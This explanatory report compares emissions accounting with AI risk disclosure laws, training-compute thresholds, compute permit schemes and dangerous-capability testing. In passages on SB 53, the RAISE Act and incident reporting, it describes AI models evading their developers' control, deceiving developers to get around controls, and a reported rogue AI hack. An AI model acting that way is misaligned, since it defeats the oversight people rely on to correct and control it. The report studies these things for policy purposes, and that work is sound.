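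The Board couldn't agree on either method. In January 2026 the Protocol published its new land standard without any rules on forest carbon. According to reddmonitor's *The Greenhouse Gas Protocol has “delegated forest carbon accounting standards”*, the news site Heatmap reported that companies could use any method if they disclosed it.

Cullenward and Heather Keith, a forest ecologist on the Board, filed their complaint early in 2026. Cullenward resigned on 8 June, alleging in his resignation letter that the Board's chair and the secretariat had acted on a confidential industry complaint about the scientists. He wrote that the chair and secretariat then presented outside experts to the Board as neutral without saying that the industry complaint had named those experts as likely supporters. He also objected to how the Protocol handled his own complaint. By his account, the outside mediator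 had only 30 hours for the work and wasn't allowed to speak to the working group's scientists.

The Protocol disputes that it seriously broke its rules. A spokesperson told Heatmap that an independent review had found "some process shortcomings" but "no material breach". Carbon Pulse's *GHG Protocol expands on review amidst controversy of scientist resignation* (2026) reports that the Protocol's staff also set out the steps of the review after the resignation. Outsiders can't easily judge between the two accounts because the Protocol decided not to publish the complaint or its official response.

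GHG Protocol has been more open about the methods themselves. Four days before Cullenward resigned, all nine Board members present, including him, voted to ask the public for comments. GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026) records a promise to release both proposals and anonymised results from the pilot tests. Cullenward saw the comment period under discussion, possibly seven months long, as a delay that would favour industry.

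The dispute continued through the summer. In August Tim Searchinger, a Princeton researcher and technical director for land issues at the World Resources Institute (WRI), said he was leaving the WRI role because of shortcomings in the process, according to Tree Frog Creative's *Dispute Over Counting Forest Carbon Roils Global Standard-Setter*. In October WRI welcomed a civil society coalition's governance principles, which call for transparent decisions, balanced participation and safeguards against conflicts of interest.

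Green concluded in 2010 that the Protocol avoided capture by industry because its founders were a self-selected group who wanted a meaningful standard. The founders could also worry less about details that companies were free to ignore. Both conditions are weaker now that thousands of companies need the figures for laws and climate targets. Legal use probably isn't the only cause of the forest dispute, since timber companies also want to make voluntary claims about their products, but it gives them a greater stake in the outcome.

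### One standard with ISO

In September 2025 the Protocol and ISO agreed to develop their standards together, about two decades after ISO had adopted a near-copy of the Protocol's. The Protocol's July 2026 plan combines the Corporate Standard, the Scope 2 and Scope 3 documents, the new work on market instruments and ISO 14064-1 into one standard with several parts. A public consultation is planned for 2027, and the final version is due in the fourth quarter of 2028. According to the plan, the timetable is longer mainly because it has to fit in ISO's procedures.

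Once the Board approves the text, it will go to the Protocol's Steering Committee and the responsible ISO committee at the same time. ISO's approval requires that two-thirds of that committee's permanent members vote in favour and that no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

Cullenward fears that the partnership will move decisions out of public view. The Protocol publishes the names of its technical working groups' members, but the rules for joint working groups with ISO don't require this and set weaker requirements for balanced membership. He said in his resignation letter that forest carbon had in effect already gone to such a group. The secretariat told the Board in June that existing ISO standards might inform the joint group's work, but that the Protocol would decide nothing on forest carbon until the public had commented.

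The forest industry has its own objections to the partnership. *Concerns Regarding ISO's Proposed Collaboration with the GHG Protocol*, a statement from the International Council of Forest and Paper Associations (ICFPA), argues that ISO's standards should remain independent. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the partnership simply gives the industry what it wants.

The new standard won't automatically change what the law requires. KPMG notes that the ISSB and the European Commission would each have to consider and consult on whether and when to adopt it. Until the ISSB adopts the new standard, companies reporting under IFRS S2 will generally have to keep using the 2004 edition, even if their voluntary programmes have switched.

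## What AI disclosure rules ask developers to measure

AI disclosure rules mostly require developers to write down their own methods for assessing risk, follow them, and publish a summary of the results. A similar climate law would let each company decide which gases to count, how to measure them, and what limit to set, and then require it to report whether it had exceeded that limit.

The main disclosure rules are the EU's AI Act, several American state laws, and a voluntary reporting framework run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

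### The American state laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first of the state laws. It applies to frontier developers, defined by how much computation they use to train a model, and puts heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The assessments must follow the developer's own framework.

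The legislature seems to have wanted more than this. It wrote in the law's opening findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is required because voluntary reports were not consistent enough. But the law standardises only the list of topics. Two developers could use different questions, graders and pass marks to test whether their models help with biological weapons, and both would comply.

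A framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, but the law doesn't name any. The best-known ones cover how a company manages risk. Saeri and colleagues point to ISO/IEC 42001, which requires a company to list every control in a catalogue and justify including or excluding each one, and to the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, which has 72 subcategories of practices. A reader could compare two companies' lists to learn what each does about risk, but not how much risk remains.

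Comparisons over time are difficult too. A developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But it doesn't have to reassess its older models, whereas the Greenhouse Gas Protocol would require a company to recalculate its base-year emissions after a comparable change. If an AI developer raised one of its thresholds, a new model could fall below the new threshold but above the old one, and readers would notice only if they compared the two frameworks.

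New York's RAISE Act is very similar to California's law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and model reports the two require as identical. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers can already register.

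The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a developer fails to comply with its own framework. Developers are therefore bound by the methods they choose, which gives them a reason to choose methods that are easy to comply with.

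Illinois followed in July 2026 with a third law, which defines catastrophic risk in almost the same way (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). It is the first to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), a requirement that starts in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

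California passed two further laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that they define an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An auditor can therefore check whether a developer followed its own framework. An emissions auditor can also check a company's total against a method that the company didn't write. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the two laws because they would set up a Californian auditing regime while national and international AI standards were still developing.

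There is a reasonable case for leaving the method open. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes an evidence dilemma in which governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, but leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 therefore relies on developers, who have most of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what they say. A test written into the law in 2025 would probably have been too easy for the models of late 2026. But verification is harder without a common method, and the report concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

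### A severity without a probability

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
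- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The RAISE Act uses the same definition.

The definition measures harm in people and dollars, and the laws settle some questions about what to count. Under the RAISE Act, for example, a fall in the value of shares isn't property damage, so a model that wiped $2 billion off a company's market value wouldn't reach the threshold through that loss alone. Both laws also exclude risks from information that people could find in a similar form outside an AI model. To apply this exclusion, a developer has to estimate what an attacker could have learned without the model. Neither law provides a method for this, which is the same kind of problem as estimating what a power grid would have emitted without a new solar farm.

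The laws' only requirement about probability is that the risk be "foreseeable and material". They don't specify a numerical probability, a time period, or a method for estimating the risk. Three hypothetical risks illustrate these gaps.

| Invented risk | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year | Over the severity threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | Yes |
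| B | 1 in 10 | 40 | 4 | No |
| C | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Yes |

Risk B would kill 40 times as many people as risk A on average, but it falls outside the definition (assuming it injures few others and does little damage). Risks A and C both fall inside it, although C is 10,000 times worse than A. The words "single incident" also exclude harms that are spread out. If criminals used a model to defraud half a million people of $3,000 each in separate scams, the losses would total $1.5 billion, but no single incident would come close to the threshold.

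Two developers with the same evidence could also report different things. One might treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe as material, while the other sets the threshold at 1 in 100 and reports no catastrophic risk. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so both developers could probably defend their reports.

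The severity threshold is still useful because it defines which harms developers should look for. But a reader of their reports can't tell whether such a harm has become more or less likely since the previous model.

The state laws come closest to a shared count in their rules on incidents. Frontier developers have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states use the same definition, which covers harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or tampering with its weights; and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Readers could follow each state's total over time but could not use it to compare developers.

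The threshold for these incidents is high. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't cover an incident the article calls "the OpenAI hack". If serious incidents like this don't count, low totals won't be very reassuring.

### The EU's requirement to estimate probability

The AI Act comes closest to requiring a shared method. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it doesn't name any. These developers must assess systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm to things such as public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act doesn't set a threshold for this harm in deaths or euros.

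The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, the signatory must test the model, work out how its capabilities could lead to harm, and estimate the probability and severity of that harm.

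The Code goes further than the American laws, which don't require anyone to estimate a probability, but it lets developers choose the format. An estimate can be a word such as "moderate", a pair of words such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. One developer could report a moderate risk of cyberattacks, while another reports a 2–5% chance of €100–500 million in damage, an expected loss of €2–25 million. Both would comply with the Code, but readers couldn't tell from the reports which model is more dangerous.

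Under the Code, developers also set their own limits on risk. They must define tiers of risk in measurable terms, mainly by what a model can do, and explain which tiers they consider acceptable. Their evaluations and risk estimates must be at least state of the art, which rules out careless work but leaves several methods to choose from.

Signatories send their full model reports to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, and publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office can therefore compare developers' full reports, which investors and researchers can't do. If it asked all developers to use the same format, it could do a good deal to standardise the estimates without a change in the law.

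The Act requires much less of most companies. Saeri and colleagues describe its disclosure duties as notices to people using an AI system and technical documentation for regulators. These companies don't have to report publicly on the AI risks they face or create.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 countries started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 to agree on principles for developers of advanced AI. The OECD launched a reporting framework for it in February 2025. Participating organisations answer questions about how they manage AI risks. Saeri and colleagues describe the framework as voluntary, self-attested and unverified.

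In the first round, 24 organisations submitted reports. Reviewers found the answers general, inconsistent in scope, and hard to compare or verify. The questions were open-ended, so an organisation could write several pages about its commitment to safety without including anything a reader could check.

Version 2.0, released in May 2026, replaced the open-ended questions with structured ones, some tailored to model developers, application providers and deployers. It also asks about systemic risks, with indicative thresholds, and invites organisations to describe situations in which their systems could pose an intolerable risk.

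Structured answers are easier to compare, but they still describe process. The framework has no questions about which risks an organisation is exposed to, or which of its safeguards addresses which risk. As Saeri and colleagues point out, a company could complete the report without naming any risk it faces.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | What developers report | Unit | Whose method | Status in December 2026 |
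|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Test results, with the probability and severity of each systemic risk, mainly to the regulator | None fixed (words, percentages or euros) | The developer's, if it is state of the art | Duties apply since August 2025; signing the Code is voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments; serious incidents | None for the risk itself; the severity threshold is in people or dollars | The developer's | In force since January 2026 |
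| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | The developer's | Amended in March 2026; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Much as in California, plus a yearly compliance audit | As in California | The developer's | Takes effect in January 2027; audits start in 2028 |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Answers to questions about risk management | None | The organisation's | Voluntary; version 2.0 since May 2026 |

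None of these rules specifies a shared method for measuring risk, though both the EU and the states decide which models to cover by counting the operations used in training. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, aiming to make them simple and verifiable by outsiders. SB 53 doesn't require a similar review of the methods developers use to assess risk.

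### Where a shared method could come from

European standards are the most developed route to standardised measurement. Once the EU recognises a harmonised standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. Until such a standard exists for the most capable models, the AI Act lets their developers rely on the Code of Practice to show compliance. A standard for running and reporting capability evaluations would help define the "standardised protocols" that Article 55 mentions.

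However, the standards that the European bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing are mainly for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act requires developers of these systems to state how accurate they are and which metrics were used. It also tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so lawmakers evidently knew that the methods were missing. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later, which leaves more time to write these methods.

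New York could also move towards a common method. The RAISE Act allows the new state office that supervises developers to consider additional reporting requirements, so the office could ask for results in a particular format. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would require the office to set minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 2028. The standards would have to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would then need a way to tell one level of risk from another, which the current law does not require anyone to do.

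In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the news outlet Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. If the regulator ran the same tests on every developer's models, the results would be much easier to compare. One proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Those limits would be hard to enforce without an agreed way to measure capabilities.

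### What companies say when the choice is theirs

Most large companies that develop or use AI are not frontier developers, and few rules require them to disclose AI risks. Saeri and colleagues at MIT FutureTech studied what large companies disclose anyway. They sampled the 100 largest listed companies in the world and a random 100 from the next 900. They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and checked whether each company acknowledged any of 24 types of AI risk. A language model did the first round of coding, and people reviewed every classification.

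Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. The researchers estimate that the share among the largest 1,000 is 62%, plus or minus about eight percentage points. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it didn't measure anything or say what it was doing about the risk.

The companies mentioned the risks that the 272 surveyed experts considered most severe no more often than other risks. Among the 100 largest companies, 41% acknowledged discrimination and 35% acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks. None acknowledged that AI could concentrate power among those who control it, or that competition between developers could lead them to neglect safety. The experts rated both among the five most severe risks.

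The gap is also wide among companies that build general-purpose AI, such as Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Of the 13 such companies in the top 100, 11 (85%) acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only two (15%) acknowledged the risk of misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the goals or values of the people who design or use it. Companies may find discrimination easier to write about because the law already covers it and established tests for it exist.

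The 15% figure is weak evidence about frontier developers as a group, because it is based on 13 companies and leaves out some of the most important ones. The researchers selected companies by stock market value, which excluded unlisted developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. OpenAI and Anthropic have published a good deal about misalignment, so including them would probably have raised the figure.

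Companies were more willing to describe safeguards than risks. The researchers found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported at least one measure to reduce AI risk. But companies rarely gave enough detail to link a measure to a particular risk, so the researchers had to drop their plan to match the two. A company with the same gap in its emissions report might list its new boilers and electric vans without saying which emissions they had reduced.

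### Partnership on AI's draft recommendations

Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft published in July, is meant to help companies of all kinds decide what to report about AI. It offers guidance on covering AI under existing reporting standards, none of which currently has its own AI topic, and does not propose a new standard. The draft covers governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets, the same four areas that the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures used in 2017.

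The section on metrics and targets recommends that companies disclose how they track whether their approach to AI is working, which metrics they use, and what goals they have set. The draft suggests metrics such as revenue and costs from AI, system performance, incident reports, audit results, and effects on jobs and human rights. It leaves the choice to each company's "best efforts and expert judgment" and doesn't define how to calculate any of them. Two companies could both report "AI incidents", with one counting every complaint about a chatbot and the other counting only lawsuits.

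Partnership on AI says this is because metrics for AI are at an early stage and many of AI's effects are "not suited to numeric measurement". It also recommends explaining the context of any numbers reported, because a number alone may not mean much to readers. This is sensible advice, but it won't make the numbers comparable.

The draft follows the usual language of financial reporting and uses "risk" for anything that could affect the company's own prospects, such as its cash flow or access to finance. It puts harm to other people under "impacts". If a developer's model helped criminals empty other people's bank accounts, the victims' losses would be an impact, and the lawsuits against the developer would be a risk. A company could therefore estimate its AI risk carefully in dollars and leave out most of the harm.

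The draft tells companies to disclose only information that is material to a report's readers. A company that reports only to investors could decide that an unlikely disaster that would mostly harm the public isn't material to them. The draft also covers reporting impacts to readers such as governments and civil society groups, but whether a company has to report to them depends on the standard it follows.

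Unlike the climate Task Force, Partnership on AI had no measurement convention to refer companies to. Most of the metrics in its draft that have established accounting rules are financial, such as revenue and costs. The draft also mentions greenhouse gas emissions, which have such rules too, as an existing metric that AI might affect.

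## Training compute, an AI quantity that already has a counting method

Unlike AI risk, training compute already has something close to a measurement convention. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It does not directly measure harm, but lawmakers use it to decide which developers have to assess and report risks.

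### The thresholds in law

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) operations. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Its count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes. A model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall under the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models but outside California's law.

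*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, explains why compute appeals to regulators. Developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Outsiders can check it against records of chip use without seeing the model. It also tracks cost, so a high threshold mostly affects well-funded companies. The AI Act uses the early estimate by requiring developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen before training begins.

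The right threshold is disputed. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's to 10²⁶ because they thought the current one would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They would use compute only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission hadn't committed to doing so, although experts and EU governments had asked for an update and tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months.

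### Two ways to estimate it

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

**training compute = number of chips × training time in seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation**

Utilisation is the share of its theoretical peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips sit idle much of the time until data arrives or earlier steps finish, and Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. Peak speed depends on the number format. A chip can typically do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that used the wrong peak speed could double or halve its estimate.

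The architecture-based method starts from the model:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that it learns from. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. This formula suits models that use all their parameters for every token. For models that use only a fraction at a time, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token would count as having 50 billion.

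Developers may use either method, or another one, as long as they judge the result to be accurate within 30% and document their assumptions. A developer that notifies the Commission gives the figure to two significant digits.

### A worked example

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is far from the frontier now, but Meta published enough about it to try both methods.

| Method | Published inputs | Calculation | Result, FLOP |
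|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 405 billion parameters; 15.6 trillion tokens | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware | 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s; peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second; utilisation of about 40% | 30.84 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.4 | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |

The inputs look consistent with each other. Meta used a cluster of 16,384 chips, so 30.84 million chip-hours would take the whole cluster about 78 days. That is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues say a large training run usually takes.

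The hardware estimate is about 16% higher than the architecture estimate. Utilisation is the least certain input, because Meta reported a range of 38% to 43% for its main training setups rather than an average over all chip-hours. The two estimates would match if utilisation averaged 34.5%, which is plausible if the hours include time when chips sat idle after a failure, or later fine-tuning that isn't in the token count. The architecture formula also leaves out some operations, whose number depends on how much text the model processes at once.

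A 16% gap is small compared with the gap between methods for Scope 3 emissions, which put the manufacturer's steel at 500 tonnes by one accepted method and 1,900 by another. It also has no legal effect here, because both estimates are above the EU's threshold and below California's. The permitted error matters only near a threshold. A developer that estimated 8 × 10²⁴ operations could have used as many as 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold, and still be within the 30% margin.

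An outsider who knew the chip-hours but not the utilisation would estimate the compute much less accurately. If they assumed the usual range of 20% to 60%, their estimate for Llama would range from 2.2 × 10²⁵ to 6.6 × 10²⁵.

Erben and colleagues recommend requiring developers to report both estimates. One depends on records of chip use and the other on the model's design and data, so a developer that wanted to understate its compute would have to falsify both sets of records consistently. Regulators could also ask cloud companies for their usage data, though it is unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators that authority.

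The method's legal status is still weak. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the guidelines aren't legally binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A formal European standard would carry more weight, but the Commission hadn't yet requested any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). SB 53 sets a compute threshold but doesn't prescribe a way to estimate compute.

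### Which operations belong to a model

Deciding what to count is harder. A developer may abandon several training runs before one succeeds. It may also train on synthetic data (examples generated by an AI model) or use distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. All of this takes compute, much of it outside the final training run.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles for settling such questions:

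1. Count all the compute and technical costs that go into a project, including abandoned runs, data preparation and the training of teacher models.
2. Leave out openly available models and data that the developer got from others for free.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't available.
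5. Require itemised reports that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for compute and for cost, and apply the rules to a developer that crosses either.
7. Update the thresholds and the accounting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

The sixth principle addresses how a developer could stay under a single cost or compute threshold by switching between data written by people, which is expensive but takes no compute, and synthetic data, which is cheap but takes a lot.

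The Commission draws a narrower boundary. An invented project shows how much this can matter.

| Activity | Compute, 10²⁴ FLOP | Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 6 | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | 1 | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning to improve the model's abilities | 0.5 | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning only to make it refuse criminal requests | 0.1 | Counted | Left out |
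| Abandoned training runs | 3 | Left out | Counted |
| Training the developer's own teacher model | 8 | Left out | Counted |
| Total | | 7.6 | 18.5 |

The EU's threshold is 10 in these units. The model is below it by the Commission's count and well above it by the other count. Erben and colleagues' own framework would also exclude the synthetic data, giving 6.6, although they acknowledge that the AI Act's introductory text lists synthetic data among the things to count.

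**Abandoned runs.** Erben and colleagues leave out experiments, which they see as adding to general knowledge about AI more than to any one model. The Commission also leaves out compute that improves a model only through lessons people learn. Casper and colleagues reply that developers sometimes train several models with different setups and keep the best, so the rejected models were part of making it. The Commission accepts this reasoning for private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. The same reasoning seems to apply to picking the best of several trained models.

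**Teacher models.** Casper and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported spending less than $6 million to develop its V3 model. That figure excluded the cost of R1, the stronger model from which V3 had learned. Excluding teachers gives other developers a reason to put most of their compute into one model and release another. Including them leads to double counting. If a developer trained ten small models from one teacher, each model's count would include all of the teacher's compute, so the ten counts could not be meaningfully added together. The Protocol allows the same double counting in Scope 3.

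Casper and colleagues exempt safety work so that a compute threshold doesn't discourage developers from making models safer. Erben and colleagues oppose this exemption because safety training often makes a model more capable too, and the two are hard to separate. In the example, the choice hardly affects the total.

**Models built on other companies' models.** The Commission treats a company as responsible for a model it has modified only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Few modifications come close. Erben and colleagues estimate that one important stage in training Tülu 405B, which other researchers made by training Llama further, took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 25,000 times less than the limit. Casper and colleagues would also let a developer leave out the compute used to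 train an open model it downloads from somebody else. They suggest an exception for models that the same developer released within, say, the previous six months, since it could otherwise publish a half-finished model and then leave the first half of the training out of its count.

These choices resemble the choice of an organisational boundary for emissions, which determines whether the manufacturer's half-owned plant adds 0, 427.5 or 855 tonnes to its total. A company that picks a favourable boundary usually still has to report its emissions, but a developer whose count stays under the threshold may avoid the duty to assess systemic risk altogether, unless the Commission designates its model anyway.

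### Why compute is like fuel and not like emissions

Training compute corresponds to the activity data in an emissions calculation, such as litres of diesel. A stable emission factor converts litres into tonnes of emissions, but no such factor converts operations into capability, let alone harm.

Training compute is linked to capability, but how closely depends on what is measured. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 231 language models showing that models trained with more compute are clearly better at predicting the next token in a text. The relationship is weaker for average scores across many tasks, and compute isn't a reliable guide to performance on any single task. This is a problem for laws about catastrophic risk, which cover particular abilities such as helping to make a biological weapon. The extra training for Tülu used about a hundred-thousandth of the original model's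 compute, and Erben and colleagues warn that techniques like this can substantially improve specific abilities that matter for systemic risk.

Better methods also keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. Suppose the amount needed falls to a third each year. A developer that used 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations for a model this year could match it next year with 9 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's threshold. A fixed threshold would then miss some dangerous models while still covering large but outdated ones.

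Erben and colleagues expect the compute needed for a given level of ability to keep falling. So far, developers have tended to put the savings into larger models instead of using less compute. The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a fixed threshold tends to cover more new models each year.

Training compute also excludes the computation a model does when people use it. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 1,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B takes roughly 8 × 10¹⁴ operations. Letting the model reason for 100,000 tokens before it answers would take about 100 times as many. Models trained to reason often do much better on hard problems when they reason for longer, but their training compute stays the same. The count also excludes improvements from combining several finished models, for example by sending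 each question to whichever model handles it best.

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It is reasonable for deciding which models deserve closer examination, because the Commission can correct mistakes by designating a model or accepting a developer's argument that its model isn't among the most advanced. Using it to compare how dangerous two models are would require a much closer link between compute and risk.

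### Tradable permits for compute

Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article published by the World Economic Forum in February 2026, would build a market on this count. His model is the EU's emissions trading system, which caps total emissions and lets companies trade permits. A regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs in a given period, and developers would need permits for their share. Independent evaluations would inform a risk multiplier, so that developers with stronger safeguards and a lower risk of misuse would need fewer permits:

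**permits needed = training compute × risk multiplier**

Suppose two developers each plan a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The first, with a multiplier of 0.5, would need permits for 10²⁶ operations, and the second, with a multiplier of 2, would need permits for 4 × 10²⁶. Since permits cost money, the second developer would have a financial reason to improve its safeguards.

The formula has the same form as activity data times an emission factor, with the multiplier in place of the factor that AI lacks. Christoph doesn't explain how to calculate the multiplier. To justify a multiplier of 2 for one developer and 0.5 for another, an evaluator would have to show that the first developer's compute is about four times as risky as the second's. Anyone who could show that would already have most of a common measure of AI risk. Christoph compares the scheme to rules that make banks hold more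 capital against riskier assets, but bank regulators can check their risk weights against a long record of loans that went bad.

Another difficulty is that a developer would need its permits before or during training, but evaluators can only test a model once it exists. The regulator could set a provisional multiplier based on the developer's previous model and adjust it afterwards. It could also base the multiplier on things it can check in advance, such as how well the developer protects its models from theft. That would be practical and might well encourage better security, but the multiplier would then reflect good practice rather than measured risk.

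A cap on the total also makes less sense for compute than for carbon dioxide. It doesn't matter to the climate which company buys a permit to emit a tonne, but it could matter a great deal which company buys permits for compute. Ten developers that each train a model with 10²⁶ operations use the same total as one developer that trains a single model with 10²⁷, but the single model would probably be much more capable than any of the ten. Trading could let one company buy enough permits to train it. The regulator would also have to keep lowering the cap to hold capabilities steady, because better methods get more out of the same compute.

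Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split up training runs to stay below the thresholds. He argues that imperfect pricing is still better than none, as carbon markets showed after a bad start. That may be true of a plain price on large training runs, which would need only the existing compute count and an agreed boundary. The risk-weighted version works only if evaluators can compare the dangers of different developers' models.

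## How developers test for dangerous capabilities and why the results do not line up

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could contribute to serious harm, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. Frontier developers publish many test results with each new model, but readers can compare few of them with a rival's. Each developer picks its own tests, decides how much help to give its model, and judges which results would indicate danger.

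### The main kinds of test

Automated benchmarks are the cheapest tests to run. A model attempts a fixed set of tasks, and software grades the answers to produce a score, such as 30 out of 50 tasks solved. Anyone who has the tasks and the grading software can repeat the test. But with only 50 tasks, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a rival developer's score of 70% wouldn't show that its model is better.

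A human uplift trial measures how much difference a model makes to people attempting a task. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a synthesis of AI safety research priorities, likens such studies to drug trials, which start small and gradually expand. Suppose 20 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task with a model's help and 12 succeed, while 7 of another 20 succeed with only a search engine. The measured uplift is 25 percentage points. With groups this small, the true uplift could plausibly be from slightly below zero to about 55 points.

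Anthropic ran a related exercise in biology for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. In one scenario, participants worked on a problem involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants, 13 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

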